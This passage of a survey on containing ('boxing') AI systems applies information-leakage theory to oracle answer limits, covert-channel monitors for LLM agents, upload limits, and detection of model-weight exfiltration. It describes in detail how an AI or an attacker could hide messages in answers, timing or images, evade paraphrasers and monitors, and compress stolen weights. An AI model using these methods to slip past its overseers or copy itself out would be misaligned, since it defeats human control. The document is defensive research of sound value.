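An observer can benefit from a leak without guessing the whole secret. If the last 17 bits of the secret are a complete password for something else, the fixed-slice program always reveals that password, while the all-or-nothing program reveals it only about one time in eight. For an observer who wants only that password, the ranking in the table is reversed.

Smith and three colleagues, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, introduced gain functions in 2012 to describe what an observer wants. A gain function g(w, x) gives a score between 0 and 1 for choosing the guess or action w when the secret is x. It can give a full score for any one of several passwords, a partial score for a near miss, or a middling score for declining to guess, so that a wrong guess costs something. Without a leak, an observer makes the choice with the highest expected score:

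V_g(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

V_g(X) is the highest average score an adversary can expect before a leak. After a leak, the adversary makes the best choice for each output, and V_g(X|Y) is the average of the resulting scores. The g-leakage is log₂ [V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X)]. If only an exact guess scores, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

*Source-level reasoning* (2024) applies this idea to source code. An analyst attaches an expression for the observer's gain to the end of a program, and formal rules convert it into an equivalent expression that applies before the program runs. The analyst can then prove from the code how much the program helps the observer achieve that gain.

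The designer of a box may not know what an observer wants, or how likely the observer thinks each secret is. Min-capacity covers this case. It is the largest min-entropy leakage a channel can produce for any set of probabilities on the secrets. It is easy to calculate by finding, for each possible output, the highest probability with which any secret produces it, then adding these probabilities and taking the base-2 logarithm. A noiseless k-bit message has 2ᵏ outputs, each of which some secret produces with certainty, so its min-capacity is k bits.

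*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) restates the Miracle Theorem, so named by its discoverers in the 2012 work. The theorem states that g-leakage never exceeds min-capacity, whatever the gain function or the observer's prior beliefs. If the min-capacity is k bits, a non-negative expected gain can rise by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. The coin-tossing argument also proves this for a k-bit message, because an observer who acts on a wrong invented message scores at least 0.

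For the noisy fan, the observer hears "fast" with probability at most ¾ and "slow" with probability at most ¾. These add up to 1.5, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. Shannon's capacity for the same fan is only 0.19 bits. Suppose a program uses the fan ten times to report ten coin flips. Without the fan, the observer guesses the whole sequence with probability 1/1,024. With it, he writes down what he hears and is right with probability (¾)¹⁰, about 1 in 18. His chance has risen by a factor of 58, which is 1.5¹⁰. A designer who put ten readings' worth of Shannon capacity, 1.9 bits, into the formula 2ᵏ would expect a factor of less than 4. The k in the bound must therefore come from either a count of possible messages or the min-capacity. Shannon's capacity is never larger than min-capacity, and with noise it can be much smaller.

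Min-capacity can also be smaller than a count of outputs suggests. Alvim and colleagues describe a system that holds a 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users and publishes the name and password of one user chosen at random. It has about a million possible outputs, which would count as almost 20 bits. But the random choice of user reveals nothing about the passwords, so the min-capacity is only 10 bits. This lower figure depends on the choice being random, because a sender who could choose the user could convey almost 10 more bits through that choice.

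*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise the probability of correctly guessing any feature of the secret, including features that are partly random. For a channel with finitely many inputs and outputs, maximal leakage has the same formula as min-capacity, as long as every input has a nonzero probability.

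The bound also covers secrets that the channel never handles. If an observer knows that people who buy a certain medicine usually have a certain illness, he can learn something about illnesses from a leak about purchases. Alvim and colleagues prove that the channel's capacity limits this indirect leakage, whatever the correlations. The result is useful for boxing an AI, because the AI may send a conclusion it has drawn from its files rather than part of the files.

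Neither of Smith's first two programs is safer for every gain function. According to a theorem that Alvim and colleagues cite, channel A never leaks more than channel B, for any gain function and any prior beliefs, if and only if someone could produce A's output by processing B's. A filter that sees only the AI's answer and shortens it therefore cannot increase the leakage through that answer. Two unrelated box designs may have no such ranking, and which one is safer then depends on what the observer wants.

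### When the bound gives no protection

The bound limits how many times a k-bit message can multiply the receiver's chance of success, so it is useful only when that chance, p, was small to begin with. Once 2ᵏ × p reaches 1, the bound no longer rules out certain success. If p was one in a thousand, 10 bits are enough to reach that point. A 168-bit sentence, like the offer to the guard, could in principle make success certain if p was at least one in about 4 × 10⁵⁰.

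A large factor can also be harmless. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a chance that rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, which is a leak of 300 bits but still leaves the observer with practically no chance of success. In their system with 1,000 passwords, the published password multiplies both the chance of guessing the entire list and the chance of guessing at least one user's password by 1,024, so both count as leaks of 10 bits. But the chance of guessing the entire list stays negligible, while the chance of guessing at least one user's password rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

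They therefore also study additive leakage, which is the observer's expected gain after the leak minus his expected gain before it. If the gains are sums of money, this is what the leak is worth to him, and he can compare it with the cost of an attack. This difference can also mislead, because a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counts the same as a rise from one in a million to just over 0.3. It is also harder to bound in advance. Finding the largest possible difference for one-try guessing, over all prior beliefs, is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the channel gets bigger.

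The limit on the factor fails if gains can be negative. Suppose a safe has 1,000 combinations, and a thief gains 1 by opening it but loses 1 if a wrong attempt sets off the alarm. Without a message, his best choice is to walk away with 0. A 10-bit message can tell him the combination and raise his expected gain from 0 to 1, so no finite factor can bound the increase. The coin-tossing argument fails because an invented message now usually leads to a loss. Adding 1 to every score restores the bound, since the alarm then scores 0, walking away 1 and opening the safe 2. But the bound then allows the thief's expected score to rise from 1 to 1,024, although he can score at most 2.

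Even a correct and useful bound on success does not bound harm, because, as Schroeder de Witt argues, a sender may use very few bits to convey the most damaging fact. The designer also has to know p, the receiver's best possible chance of success without the message, which is different from the chance that he would have acted anyway. For a thief who lacks a 128-bit key, p is tiny and easy to calculate, but a guard who holds the key to the box could always have opened it, so his p is 1.

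## Limits on the answers a boxed AI may give

The factor 2ᵏ stays small only if k is small, and a designer can choose k for at least one channel, the answers that people read. The usual proposal is to make the AI an oracle, a system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that an oracle that takes only yes/no questions could give its best guess as a single bit (quoted in the encyclopaedia article *AI capability control*).

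### Answers from a list

If the AI must pick its answer from a fixed list of N, each answer carries at most log₂ N bits. This limit holds whatever the AI's knowledge or goals, as long as a simple program that the AI cannot alter rejects anything not on the list. But shortening the list also reduces how much the person asking can learn from each answer.

| Permitted answer | N | Bits | What the asker gives up |
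|---|---|---|---|
| One page of text | | 24,000 | Anything longer than a page |
| A probability from .000 to .999 | 1,000 | 9.97 | The reasoning behind it |
| One of 16 listed options | 16 | 4 | Any idea that is not on the list |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 | Degrees of confidence |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | Any sign that the AI doesn't know |

The figure for the page assumes 500 words, or about 3,000 characters at eight bits each. The exact wording of a rule can also matter. Three decimal places allow 1,000 probabilities, but with three significant figures, the AI can also choose how many zeros follow the decimal point. If the first nonzero digit can be in any of ten decimal places, there are 9,000 possible answers, or 13.1 bits.

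Stuart Armstrong suggested the three-way answer in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which draws on *Thinking Inside the Box*, a longer paper he wrote with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. He expected the restriction to slow down social engineering, in which the AI talks people into doing what it wants, but did not expect it to stop the AI from influencing people through the content of its answers, for example by steering research in a direction it prefers. In *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*, Armstrong and Yampolskiy call oracles strictly safer than general AIs but "not particularly safe".

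Armstrong returned to the idea with Xavier O'Rorke in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers, and its reward depends on choosing the correct one. The list limits what the AI can transmit, and the reward encourages accuracy. However, the oracle can't provide a solution that the people who write the list have not thought of.

### Yampolskiy's safe questions

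In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy set out levels of communication with a boxed AI, from unrestricted exchange to none at all. His proposed protocol is close to the most restrictive level and limits the questions as well as the answers.

He defines a safe question as one that people could answer without the AI, given enough time. He gives the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. She thinks they are equally likely to work, and asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one works and she picked the first at random, she would need either three years or six, or four and a half on average. A correct answer from the AI saves her a year and a half on average. A malicious answer makes her take six years, which could also have happened without the AI.

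Each part of the protocol limits the AI in a different way. The scientist supplies both options, so the AI cannot introduce a dangerous one of its own. The options look equally good to her, so a bad answer leaves her no worse off than an unlucky guess would. A one-bit answer also leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy suggests that a group of experts check that each question is safe. He would also have unintelligent programs, with no power to release the AI, handle all supervision, maintenance and interaction, so that the AI has nobody to bargain with while it works.

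Finally, the protocol shuffles the answers securely before releasing them. If the AI receives ten questions together and may answer them in any order, it can choose among 3,628,800 orders. The order alone can then carry 21.8 bits, over twice as much as the answers. A shuffle that the AI cannot predict or influence removes this channel. The ten answers still carry up to 10 bits to anyone who knows which question each belongs to.

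Yampolskiy believed that the protocol was verifiably secure against leaks, even if the AI had read a full description of it. That is plausible for a single answer, but the comparison with a coin toss becomes less reassuring as the number of questions grows. An AI that answers 20 safe questions can deliberately make all 20 choices go wrong, which coin tosses would do only about once in a million times. This is the 2ᵏ bound again, with k equal to 20.

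The protocol's safe questions can speed up work that people already know how to do, but they exclude the problems people can't solve themselves, where they would most want a superhuman machine. It may also be hard to find important questions with two answers that are equally likely and equally harmless. After a long run of good answers, operators would have reason to ask for a third option, and later for a sentence of explanation. A one-bit limit also doesn't guarantee that the AI can't trick its operator, because an answer's persuasiveness depends on more than its length.

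### The account for 1,000 answers

A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, so 1,000 answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text at 8 bits each. That is far too little to copy out the AI itself, but enough to leak seven 128-bit encryption keys.

The account is correct only if the asker can observe nothing but a yes or a no. If the AI can also decline to answer, there are three outcomes, and 1,000 questions allow 1,585 bits. The timing of the answer can also carry information. Suppose the AI has one minute to respond, and the asker can see which second the answer arrives in. A yes or a no can arrive in any of 60 seconds, which makes 120 outcomes, and silence makes 121. Each question then allows 6.9 bits, of which the choice between yes and no accounts for only one.

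A repeated question counts again unless the AI is certain to answer it the same way. An operator who asks every question three times to check the AI's consistency therefore triples the count. Answers given to different people must also be added together if those people may share them. Five departments that each ask the same AI 1,000 different questions can learn 5,000 answers between them, even if the box limits each department to 1,000.

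| What the askers can observe | Most bits |
|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 |
| 1,000 yes/no answers | 1,000 |
| The same, with refusals | 1,585 |
| The same, with refusals and the second of arrival | 6,919 |
| Five departments with 1,000 questions each, pooled | 34,594 |
| One page of stored text | 24,000 |

With these additions, a system that its designers describe as giving one-bit answers can let out more than a page of text.

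A simple program outside the AI's control can correct most of this. It can hold every answer until the minute is over and release "no" if none has arrived. The asker then sees one of two outcomes at a fixed time, so the count returns to 1 bit per question. The program can also store each answer and replay it when anyone repeats the question, and it can keep one allowance for the whole organisation instead of one for each person. A reworded question still has to count as new, because the program cannot detect whether two questions mean the same thing.

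These corrections also have drawbacks. If the AI answers questions one at a time, 1,000 answers now take 16 hours and 40 minutes, even if it needs only a second for each. Nobody can tell a real "no" from a failure. If a shared allowance runs out, the last department to ask gets no answer.

Timing also affects whether it is better to ask many small questions or a few large ones. Armstrong thought that richer answers increase the risk, but that needing fewer follow-up questions might offset this. With perfect control of timing, the two approaches carry about the same number of bits. An asker can find a probability to the nearest thousandth with ten yes/no questions, by halving the range each time, and a single three-figure answer also carries roughly ten bits. Without control of timing, the richer answer is safer. If the asker can see the second in which each answer arrives and whether the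 AI refuses, the ten yes/no questions allow 69 bits, while the single three-figure answer allows only 16.

Turchin (2021) argues for limiting how many times a boxed AGI is run. When containment is measured in bits, capping the number of answers matters as much as capping their length, and capping their number has the advantage that a mechanical counter can enforce it.

### Checking the answers

The account limits everything the answers can carry, including the information the asker wanted. If a question has one right answer, an AI that always tells the truth can't choose its answer, so it can't use that answer to send anything else. Checking for false answers therefore reduces the room for a hidden message.

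Armstrong's method is to ask only questions that people could eventually solve, and to check, say, a thousand of the answers thoroughly. The checkers must choose which answers to check at random, after the AI has answered, because an AI that could recognise a test question might treat it differently. If 3 in every 1,000 answers were false, a thousand random checks would have only a 5 per cent chance of missing all the false ones. Finding no false answers is good evidence that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, however many answers the AI has given.

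Suppose the AI can give at most three false answers to its next 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It can still choose which answers, if any, are false, and there are about 167 million ways to do so. Somebody who knows all the right answers could read 27 bits from this choice, compared with 1,000 if the AI were free to answer as it liked. The limit greatly reduces what the AI can leak, but checking it means solving a thousand problems that people had hoped to leave to the AI. Random checks are also unlikely to catch a rare lie. If one answer in a million is false, it may still be the one that matters, and a thousand checks have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

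Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie works only if they all tell the same one, which is unlikely if their motives differ and none knows the others' motives. A yes/no question has only one possible lie, so two lying oracles agree automatically, and the method needs longer answers to be a good test. The amount of information released also depends on how the answers are reported. An asker who sees the separate yes/no answers of five oracles receives up to 5 bits. If a program reports only "all yes", "all no" or "disagreement", the asker receives at most 1.58 bits.

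Armstrong also recommends resetting the oracle after each run, so that it cannot remember earlier answers. This makes some long-term plans harder, such as spreading one message over many answers, but it does not reduce the number of bits in each answer. It also prevents the oracle from building on earlier work, and the asker has to supply the background every time. Including the oracle's previous answers in that background restores some of the memory that the reset removed.

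### Hidden content in permitted output

Most people who use AI want paragraphs, pictures or working code, and the number of possible outputs of this kind is too large to give a useful limit on leakage. A page could carry 24,000 bits, but an AI that used all of them for a secret message would produce gibberish, and the operator would notice. The practical question is how many bits the AI can hide in a page that still reads like an honest answer.

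Ira Moskowitz had already found capacity inadequate for short messages. In *Capacity Is the Wrong Paradigm* (2002), he, LiWu Chang and Richard Newman argued that it is the wrong measure altogether for hidden messages of this kind (steganography). Capacity is a long-run rate and doesn't measure whether anyone notices the message. A hidden message fails if an overseer spots it, even if every bit would have arrived. A single picture or page is also limited in size, so it may not provide the long run that a code needs to overcome the noise.

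One proposal is to judge a hiding method by three properties together. Payload is how much the method can hide in one object, detectability is how easily an overseer can tell that the object contains a hidden message, and robustness is how well the message survives changes to the object, such as compression or editing. Improving one property usually makes another worse. Repeating every hidden bit three times makes the message more robust but cuts the payload to a third, and hiding more in the same page generally makes the message easier to detect.

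The designer of a box can limit the length of answers to reduce the payload of a hidden message, monitor the answers to make detection more likely, or rewrite them to test the message's robustness. Rewriting has an advantage when the sender is cleverer than the overseer, because it can destroy a message that nobody has found.

### Measuring what gets through

In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) builds a system of this kind and measures how much leakage remains. The system monitors agents that can send messages and files on a user's behalf. These agents are based on large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent sends, but not the computer it runs on.

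All outgoing text passes through a single monitor, which inspects it in ten stages in a fixed order. A stage can pass the text on, rewrite it, delay it or block it. The first stage puts the text into a standard form, and later stages can standardise its wording or have another language model rephrase it. The monitor also keeps an allowance of suspicious content for each destination, which refills at a steady rate. It deducts suspicious content from the allowance using deliberately high estimates, and can delay or block further suspicious messages when the allowance runs out.

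Separate scramblers reduce the precision of colours in pictures and remove sounds that people can't hear. Metere argues that no program can reliably tell genuine media from data made to look or sound like it, so the system checks for a digital signature instead. A recording or chart signed by an approved source passes unchanged, and the scramblers process everything else. The protection therefore depends on the source being secure, because an attacker who takes over an approved program can make it sign anything until it restarts.

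To measure residual capacity, Metere wrote fifteen encoders that hide random bits in text, pictures or sound, and a matching decoder for each. An encoder hides a bit X, the monitor processes the output, and the decoder reads a bit Y from the processed output. Metere estimated the capacity as the mutual information between X and Y over many trials.

A small sample makes this estimate too high. When a thousand coin tosses are compared with a thousand unrelated ones, they will rarely match exactly 500 times, and any departure from 500 looks like a little information. Metere therefore applies the Miller-Madow correction. For two possible inputs, two possible outputs and N tested bits, it subtracts

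1 / (2N ln 2)

from the estimate, which is about 0.0007 bits when N is 1,000. A result below zero counts as zero.

With enforcement on at every stage, fourteen of the fifteen encoders got nothing measurable through. The exception encoded data in the average brightness of each picture. The monitor cannot standardise brightness without making dark and bright charts look the same, so it rounds it to one of eight levels. Each picture can still carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, down from about 8. At that rate, 43 pictures are enough to send a 128-bit key, unless the ledger blocks the transfer.

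The results are weaker with the default settings, under which several stages only record what they find, to avoid damaging honest messages. The average reduction over the text and timing channels is then 60.2 per cent. That average means little against a sender who can choose the encoder, because four of the text encoders still delivered everything. The monitor flagged those four in every trial but did not reduce their capacity, so the practical result depends on whether anybody reads the log in time.

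These limits also make the agent less useful. Rounding message release times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at fixed intervals closed it, but users then have to wait for each reply, so this setting is off by default. Having a second model rephrase the text takes time and money, and the text may contain instructions that subvert the rephrasing. If the second model is unavailable, the text goes through without rephrasing. Metere left this model out of the measurements because its results are not reproducible.

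### Why a measured zero is not a proof

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which any sender could transmit information. Metere's estimates describe what fifteen particular senders achieved with particular decoders. Each is therefore an estimate of a lower bound on capacity, and a lower bound of zero is compatible with any capacity.

Metere's tests on pictures show that testing only one encoder can mislead. Each colour in a picture normally has 256 levels. When the scrambler reduced these to 128, the decoder for one encoder was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while the decoder for a slightly different encoder was right 100 per cent of the time. An analyst who had tried only the first would have reported that the channel was closed. The default of 64 levels defeats both encoders, but Metere acknowledges that a further variant would still deliver its whole message.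 Stopping that variant requires 32 levels, at which the damage to the picture starts to show.

A measurement of zero leakage can also miss a small leak from an encoder that the analyst tested. With 1,000 tested bits, a channel that passes 0.001 bits for each bit sent would measure as exactly zero about two times in five. An agent that could use such a channel 128,000 times could in principle leak a 128-bit key. More trials would reduce this error, but the published text results use only 20 trials for each encoder and setting, with several bits in each trial.

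Metere points out that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message, and does not claim to have proved that nothing leaks. Metere presents the encoders as a starting set for others to extend. The tests are most useful for comparing defences and finding holes in them. Because the monitor's designer also chose the encoders, tests by independent attackers who know the design would be stronger evidence.

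### What theory allows for ordinary text

A proof of a limit on hidden messages would have to cover every possible way of encoding them. If an overseer knows how likely an honest AI would be to write each possible page, a dishonest AI must match those probabilities exactly to escape every statistical test. Its hidden message then cannot contain more information than the page itself, which is the page's entropy. Shannon estimated the entropy of ordinary English at roughly 1 bit per character, so a page of 3,000 characters could hide up to about 3,000 bits without any statistical trace, three times as much as 1,000 yes/no answers.

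This limit matters in practice because researchers have designed methods of hiding messages in a language model's text that statistical tests provably cannot detect. Metere concludes from these methods that detection alone is a losing strategy. An overseer could reduce the entropy to zero by requiring the AI to answer each question with a single predetermined text. But to enforce this, the overseer would need a trusted copy of the AI to generate that text, and would then have little reason to consult the untrusted one.

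It is unknown how much of this room a real model can use. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as open problems what theory can say about how much can be hidden in natural language and how much models could hide in practice. Cryptographically strong methods usually need longer chains of computation than a language model performs internally, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them or whether training would encourage it to. Simpler codes are a more immediate concern, because in two empirical studies from 2025 that AISI cites, models developed ciphers without being told to.

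Another question on the agenda is whether anyone can prove bounds for existing defences, such as paraphrasing. Even a perfect paraphraser, which removed every trace of the AI's choice of words, would have to keep the meaning. If the AI could have given any of a million honest-sounding answers, its choice among them would still carry almost 20 bits. To lower that number, the designer has to restrict what the AI may assert, which leads back to a list of permitted answers.

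## Upload limits and the time it takes to copy a model out

A page of natural text can hide up to about 3,000 bits, which is plenty for a password but almost nothing compared with the AI itself. A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If the weights can leave only through a network connection, a cap on outgoing data (an upload limit, or egress limit) sets a minimum time for copying them:

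minimum copying time = size in bits / rate in bits per second

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each occupies 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Upload limit | Trillion-weight model | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 0.00003 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.0003 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | about 250,000 years | 256 seconds |

At the Orange Book's figure of 1 bit per second, copying out a model's weights would take too long to be practical, but a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes. Bandwidth is a good measure of the risk that a model will be copied out, because nobody outside can run the model until enough of it has arrived.

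Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting total uploads in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Model weights are much larger than most secrets, such as source code or the emails of dissidents, so he argued that a limit might stop even an attacker who had completely taken over the servers that run the model. The limit is also relatively simple to enforce. It can be a physical property of the outgoing link, so that it doesn't depend on software the attacker may control or on anyone's ability to interpret the traffic. Greenblatt was unsure whether a low enough limit was practical. Even without one, an attacker would need to control a substantial share of the servers' upload bandwidth, which could itself be an obstacle.

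### What developers and RAND have said

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4. They include "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold model weights. Anthropic considered these more experimental than its other new controls. The document gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't use it to calculate a copying time. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It said the work had already required it to learn how data leaves its systems, and that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The Level 3 standard did not cover state attackers who specifically target the company, or insiders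 with access to the weights.

Roy Rinberg, who has studied the problem with Keri Warr of Anthropic, later wrote on LessWrong that the company "has adopted upload limits".

Later papers draw on a 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research organisation, for both quantities in the formula, the rate and the size. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites RAND's observation that hundreds of gigabytes often flow through a provider's data centres each day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites RAND's warning that a model's effective size is uncertain, because companies commonly run models in a form two or even four times smaller than the original.

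### Room for honest traffic

An upload limit has to leave room for paying customers' answers. Suppose a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, or 93 megabits per second on average. Any lower limit would delay answers, but at that rate someone could copy out the trillion-weight model in a day. The limit must also apply to the servers' combined output. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

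Compressing the answers would allow a lower upload limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a model rewrote its answer concisely, and a compression program that used a language model to predict the text then reduced it to about 3 per cent of the original size. A terabyte of answers would shrink to 30 gigabytes and, with the limit lowered to match, the minimum copying time would rise from one day to 33. However, the customer gets a shorter answer than the model first wrote, and a computer on the receiving side of the limited connection has to run a language model to decompress it.

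An attacker who wants to stay hidden can't fill the whole connection with weights. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who controls a server and hides pieces of the model in ordinary answers to accounts that he also controls. The copying time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. For a model roughly like GPT-4, they assume 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth. With their estimates of daily use, the formula gives these times:

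| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the defender has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any day, a thief who copies the uncompressed model out through text succeeds about 0.25 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent if he uses compression. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out how greater activity might raise the chance of detection, so it probably overstates how often the fastest attacks succeed.

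Speech takes a thousand times as much traffic as text, but the servers that hold the language model's weights only need to send text. If other machines turn that text into sound and pictures, the operator can tightly limit the link between them and those servers.

### Checking answers against a trusted copy

Calculating copying time from an upload limit alone assumes that every outgoing bit could carry part of the model. If the operator can show that most of those bits carry none of it, the same limit implies a much longer copying time. Adam Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposed screening for text to which a language model assigns low probability. This screening catches crude encodings, but a careful attacker can hide data in choices between equally natural words.

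Rinberg and colleagues make a stricter comparison. A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random number generator picks one. If the operator records the generator's starting value, a second computer with the same model can work out which token the server should have sent. The two computers may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. In these experiments, this could happen at about 2 per cent of positions. The verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is to have been generated honestly, and accepts those above a threshold.

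The verifier would accept only a few tokens at each position, so adding up the base-2 logarithms of the number of acceptable tokens at each position gives a bound on how many bits the whole answer can hide. Tokens below the threshold count as "suspicious" if they are among the model's few most likely tokens, and as "dangerous" otherwise. With a cutoff at the eighth rank, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, while a dangerous one can carry about 17 if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

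Rinberg and colleagues tested the method with 500 prompts on models of up to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bound was less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the traffic, so an attacker who avoids detection needs at least 200 times as long to copy a model out. A one-terabyte model that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days. This comparison assumes that, without the method, the attacker could fill all the outgoing traffic with weights. If he could use only a tenth of it because his output must be natural text, as Brown and colleagues assume, the method slows him by a factor closer to 20.

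The paper is inconsistent about its false-alarm rate. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or one in 100, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. If these are rates per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens could have five false flags at the first rate, while at the second there would be one false flag in every 20 such answers.

The threat model allows the attacker to control the server and everything it sends, while an accomplice outside chooses the questions. It assumes that there are no side channels, that the verifier is honest, and that a secure log records every question, answer and seed. It also assumes that the attacker can't influence the seeds, which he could use to send a message, or predict which answers the verifier will check. Under these assumptions, the operator needs to check only a sample. If 1 per cent of answers hide something, 460 random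 checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can examine every position at once.

The method protects against a dishonest server but not a dishonest model, which is its most important gap for boxing an AI. If the model writes a hidden message, the trusted copy will produce the same message and the answer will pass. Rinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they don't defend against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

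### Catching a patient thief

An alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token will sooner or later go off on honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers instead. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contained a mismatch wider than a given margin, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate, from 125 honest answers, of the rate at which rounding alone causes such mismatches. Before the monitor receives the answer, it sets λ, which controls how strongly it reacts. It keeps a score for each of seven margins and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200.

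For honest traffic, the average factor is at most 1 if q is not too low. In that case, a score that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Adding another 0.5 per cent for the chance that q is too low brings the overall false-alarm limit to 1 per cent. This limit holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those used for calibration, so an attacker who can change the mix of prompts may be able to break it.

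Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker on four models, using 1,000 sequences of 250 answers resampled from recorded ones. The monitor detected an attacker who didn't know the seed in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm. Rinberg and colleagues' earlier classifier, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, missed this attacker every time and raised a false alarm on every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine flags over time, so this tested only one way to use their classifier.

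An attacker who knows the seed can alter tokens only at near-ties, where rounding could plausibly explain the change. The monitor always caught him on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught him within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. At the higher rate, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at about four bytes per token, would take almost three years to leak the trillion-weight model, even if every answer carried hidden data. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

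### How much a thief has to copy

All these times depend on the size of the smallest useful copy, which may be much smaller than the file on the server. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, the weights contain 2 to 10 times less information than their stored size suggests. In principle, a thief could remove this redundancy without changing any weight. A tenfold reduction would cut the time to copy the trillion-weight model at 10 megabits per second from nine days to 22 hours.

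A thief can also accept a damaged copy if further training will repair it. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on about 0.01 per cent of the amount of text its developers had used. It scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. If the result carried over to the trillion-weight model, copying it out at 1 megabit per second would take 13 days instead of 93.

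The result may not carry over to larger models. When the researchers compressed a 7-billion-weight model to about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training as the small model. They suggest that a 70-billion-weight model could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on full tests of that model. Even the 32-fold compression in the table of copying times would leave only half a bit per weight. At 0.58 bits per weight, the small model scored 48.4 per cent, where guessing would give about 25.

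Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. An operator can try to make a partial copy even less useful by regularly transforming the weights in a way that doesn't change the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. When Brown and colleagues tested this, an attacker could undo the transformation for a single layer with little extra training, but recovering a whole model appeared much harder.

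A model stolen slowly may also be out of date by the time the copy is complete. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a copy which takes months or years to assemble may no longer be valuable. This is a reasonable argument about a commercial rival, but a model with dangerous capabilities doesn't become harmless when its developer releases a better one.

A thief may not need the weights, because he can train his own model on the answers of the one he wants to copy. This is called distillation, and Brown and colleagues note that the result is usually much worse than the original. Still, very few bits can carry some help. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues let a small model ask a larger one ten yes/no questions about each problem. The small model got 23 per cent right on school mathematics problems that at first only stronger models had solved. But it got 19 per cent right when it answered its own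 questions, so most of the gain came from the extra thinking. Large-scale distillation uses the model's genuine answers, which a verifier will pass, and an upload limit high enough to serve ordinary customers also lets a thief collect answers by asking ordinary questions.

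## Side channels: measured rates and proved bounds

The scheme for checking a model's answers against a trusted copy assumes that the server has no side channels. If it has any, an answer can pass every check on its text and still leak information through the timing of each word. The literature on such leaks contains both rates that experimenters have achieved and limits that no sender or observer can exceed.

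### From accidental leak to deliberate signal

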